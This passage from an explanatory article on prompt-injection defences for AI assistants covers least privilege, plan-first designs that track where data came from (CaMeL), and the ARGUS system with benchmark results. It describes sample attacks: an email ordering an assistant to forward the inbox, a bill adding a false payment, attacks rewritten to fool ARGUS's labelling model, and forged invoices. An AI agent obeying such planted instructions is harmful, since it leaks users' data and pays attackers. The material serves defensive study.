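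The fraudster may have many attempts too. If the shop's assistant is open to the public, he can post an instruction, ask a question that retrieves it, read the answer and edit the post. He can also leave one post in place for a thousand customers, and if it succeeds 1 percent of the time, it will affect about ten of them. These attempts are less independent, because a post that fails once will often fail again with the same model.

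Adding more defences doesn't always help. Natanzi and Tang warn that defences against single attacks rarely combine well, and Guo and colleagues found some evidence for this. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking one made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After they had trained the model, further measures of this kind improved robustness little, reduced capability more, and sometimes reduced both. The check on responses did, however, slow an attacking model that learned from its failures.

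### An email that may not choose the recipient

All of these methods try to stop the model from following a planted instruction. An operator can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow one, and build the application to limit the consequences. Natanzi and Tang's list of defences includes the principle of least privilege, which means giving the model only the permissions its task requires. For example, a planted instruction can't make an assistant forward an inbox if the assistant has no permission to send email.

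But many useful tasks need more permissions. Suppose an employee at the shop asks her assistant to send her colleague Anna the delivery date from a supplier's latest email. The email also contains an order to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. Wallace and colleagues use an email with a similar order as an example. To do the task, the assistant has to read the supplier's email and be able to send one.

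The application can handle the request as follows:

1. A model that has seen only the employee's request writes a plan: open the email, extract the date, look up Anna in the address book and send her the date. The software then fixes this plan, so nothing in the email can add a step.
2. A second model, which has no access to any tools, reads the email and returns a date. The software rejects anything that isn't a date.
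3. The software records where each piece of data came from. Anna's address comes from the request and the address book, and the date comes from the email.
4. Before sending, the software checks the recipient. The message may contain data from the email, but the address may not.

The record has to survive when a step combines data. If S(a) is the set of sources behind a, and f is any step that uses a and b, then

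$$S(f(a,b))=S(a)\cup S(b)$$

The software sends the message only if

$$S(\text{recipient})\subseteq\{\text{request},\text{address book}\}$$

Anna's address passes this test. The outside address fails because its only source is the email. An address that combines Anna's name from the request with a domain from the email also fails, because the email is one of its sources.

The wording of the email doesn't matter here because the software checks sources. An attacker could repeat the attempt 100 times and the outside address would fail the check every time. But the rules must cover every way data can leave. In EchoLeak, the data left in the web address of an image, so the software must treat image addresses as recipients too.

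CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Weng and colleagues class it as information-flow control, meaning rules about where data from each source may go.

### When the email has to decide

The strict rule fails when the user wants the email to determine the action. If the employee asks the assistant to do what Alice asked in her email, a plan written without reading the email can't contain the right steps. If the employee asks it to pay the latest electricity bill, the account number has to come from the bill.

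Weng and colleagues built a test from 40 tasks of this kind and attacked each in eight ways. In one example, a bill contains an instruction to pay the same amount again to another account as a service charge. ToolFilter, an earlier defence, lets the agent use only the tools that the request seems to need. The agent needs the payment tool to pay the bill, so ToolFilter allowed both the real payment and the false one.

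Their own system, ARGUS, lets retrieved text influence an action but checks the reasons for it. It records which texts and earlier actions led to each new action. As the agent reads a document, a language model labels each part normal if it fits the task and earlier evidence supports it, and anomalous otherwise. The service charge is anomalous because nothing the agent has read supports it. Before the agent pays, sends or changes anything, ARGUS traces each detail of the action back to its source. It allows the action only if the normal parts alone justify it and it stays within the user's request. Otherwise, it blocks the action and gives the agent a hint about what to verify.

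The table compares ARGUS with ToolFilter, ACE and DRIFT. ACE and DRIFT derive a plan from the user's request before the agent reads other text.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks with a blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | not applicable |
| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 25.0% |
| ACE | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% | 12.5% |
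| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 7.5% |

Limiting the agent to a plan or a list of tools greatly reduced the number of tasks it completed here, even without an attack. Its completion rate fell by 12.5 percentage points with ACE or DRIFT and by 27.5 points with ToolFilter. ARGUS lowered the rate by 5 points, which is only two of the 40 tasks, and used 24 percent more tokens. The tasks were chosen to be hard for fixed plans, so the loss would probably be smaller in an office where most requests name the recipient and the action.

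None of the defences in the table helped the agent complete more tasks under attack. ARGUS prevented most of the false payments, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks with it than with no defence. These defences would therefore do little against an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from doing its work.

ARGUS also gives up the firm guarantee of the recipient rule, because a language model (GPT-4o-mini in these tests) assigns its labels, and an attacker can try to mislead that model too. The protection depends heavily on those labels. When Weng and colleagues treated every document as normal, attack success rose from 3.8 to 25.0 percent. People who knew exactly how ARGUS works then rewrote the attacks. Overall success rose only to 5.9 percent, but it rose from 2.5 to 15.0 percent for attacks hidden in messages between agents, which naturally contain claims about what the user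 wants. Each rewritten attack ran only once, so the test doesn't show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### Permitted actions with wrong content

A defence that controls an agent's actions can still let it act on false information. In one of Weng and colleagues' cases, an attacker forged a whole invoice, so the only account number the agent could find was the attacker's. The invoice was internally consistent, and ARGUS allowed the payment. Weng and colleagues suggest signed records and checks on who issued an invoice, both of which are controls on sources.

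The recipient rule has the same limit. If the supplier's email gives a false delivery date, Anna receives it, because the rule protects the address but lets the email supply the content. A question-answering assistant often produces only an answer. When the shop's assistant repeats the forum's notice about one-year refunds, it takes no unauthorised action. The customer reads the answer and pays the handling fee herself. The software could use its record of sources to warn her that the information comes from a forum post, but it would still deliver the false claim.

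Outdated text can pass even stricter rules, because it often comes from a trusted source. Suppose the shop lets its assistant pay refunds, but only when one of the shop's own pages supports them. This stops the forum posts. On 20 October, a customer asks for a refund on a coat she bought 45 days earlier, on 5 September. The forgotten article from 2023 allows refunds for 60 days, and the shop's staff wrote it, so the software approves a refund that the current rule doesn't allow. To prevent this, the software has to check both who wrote the page and whether the rule was in force on the day she bought the coat.
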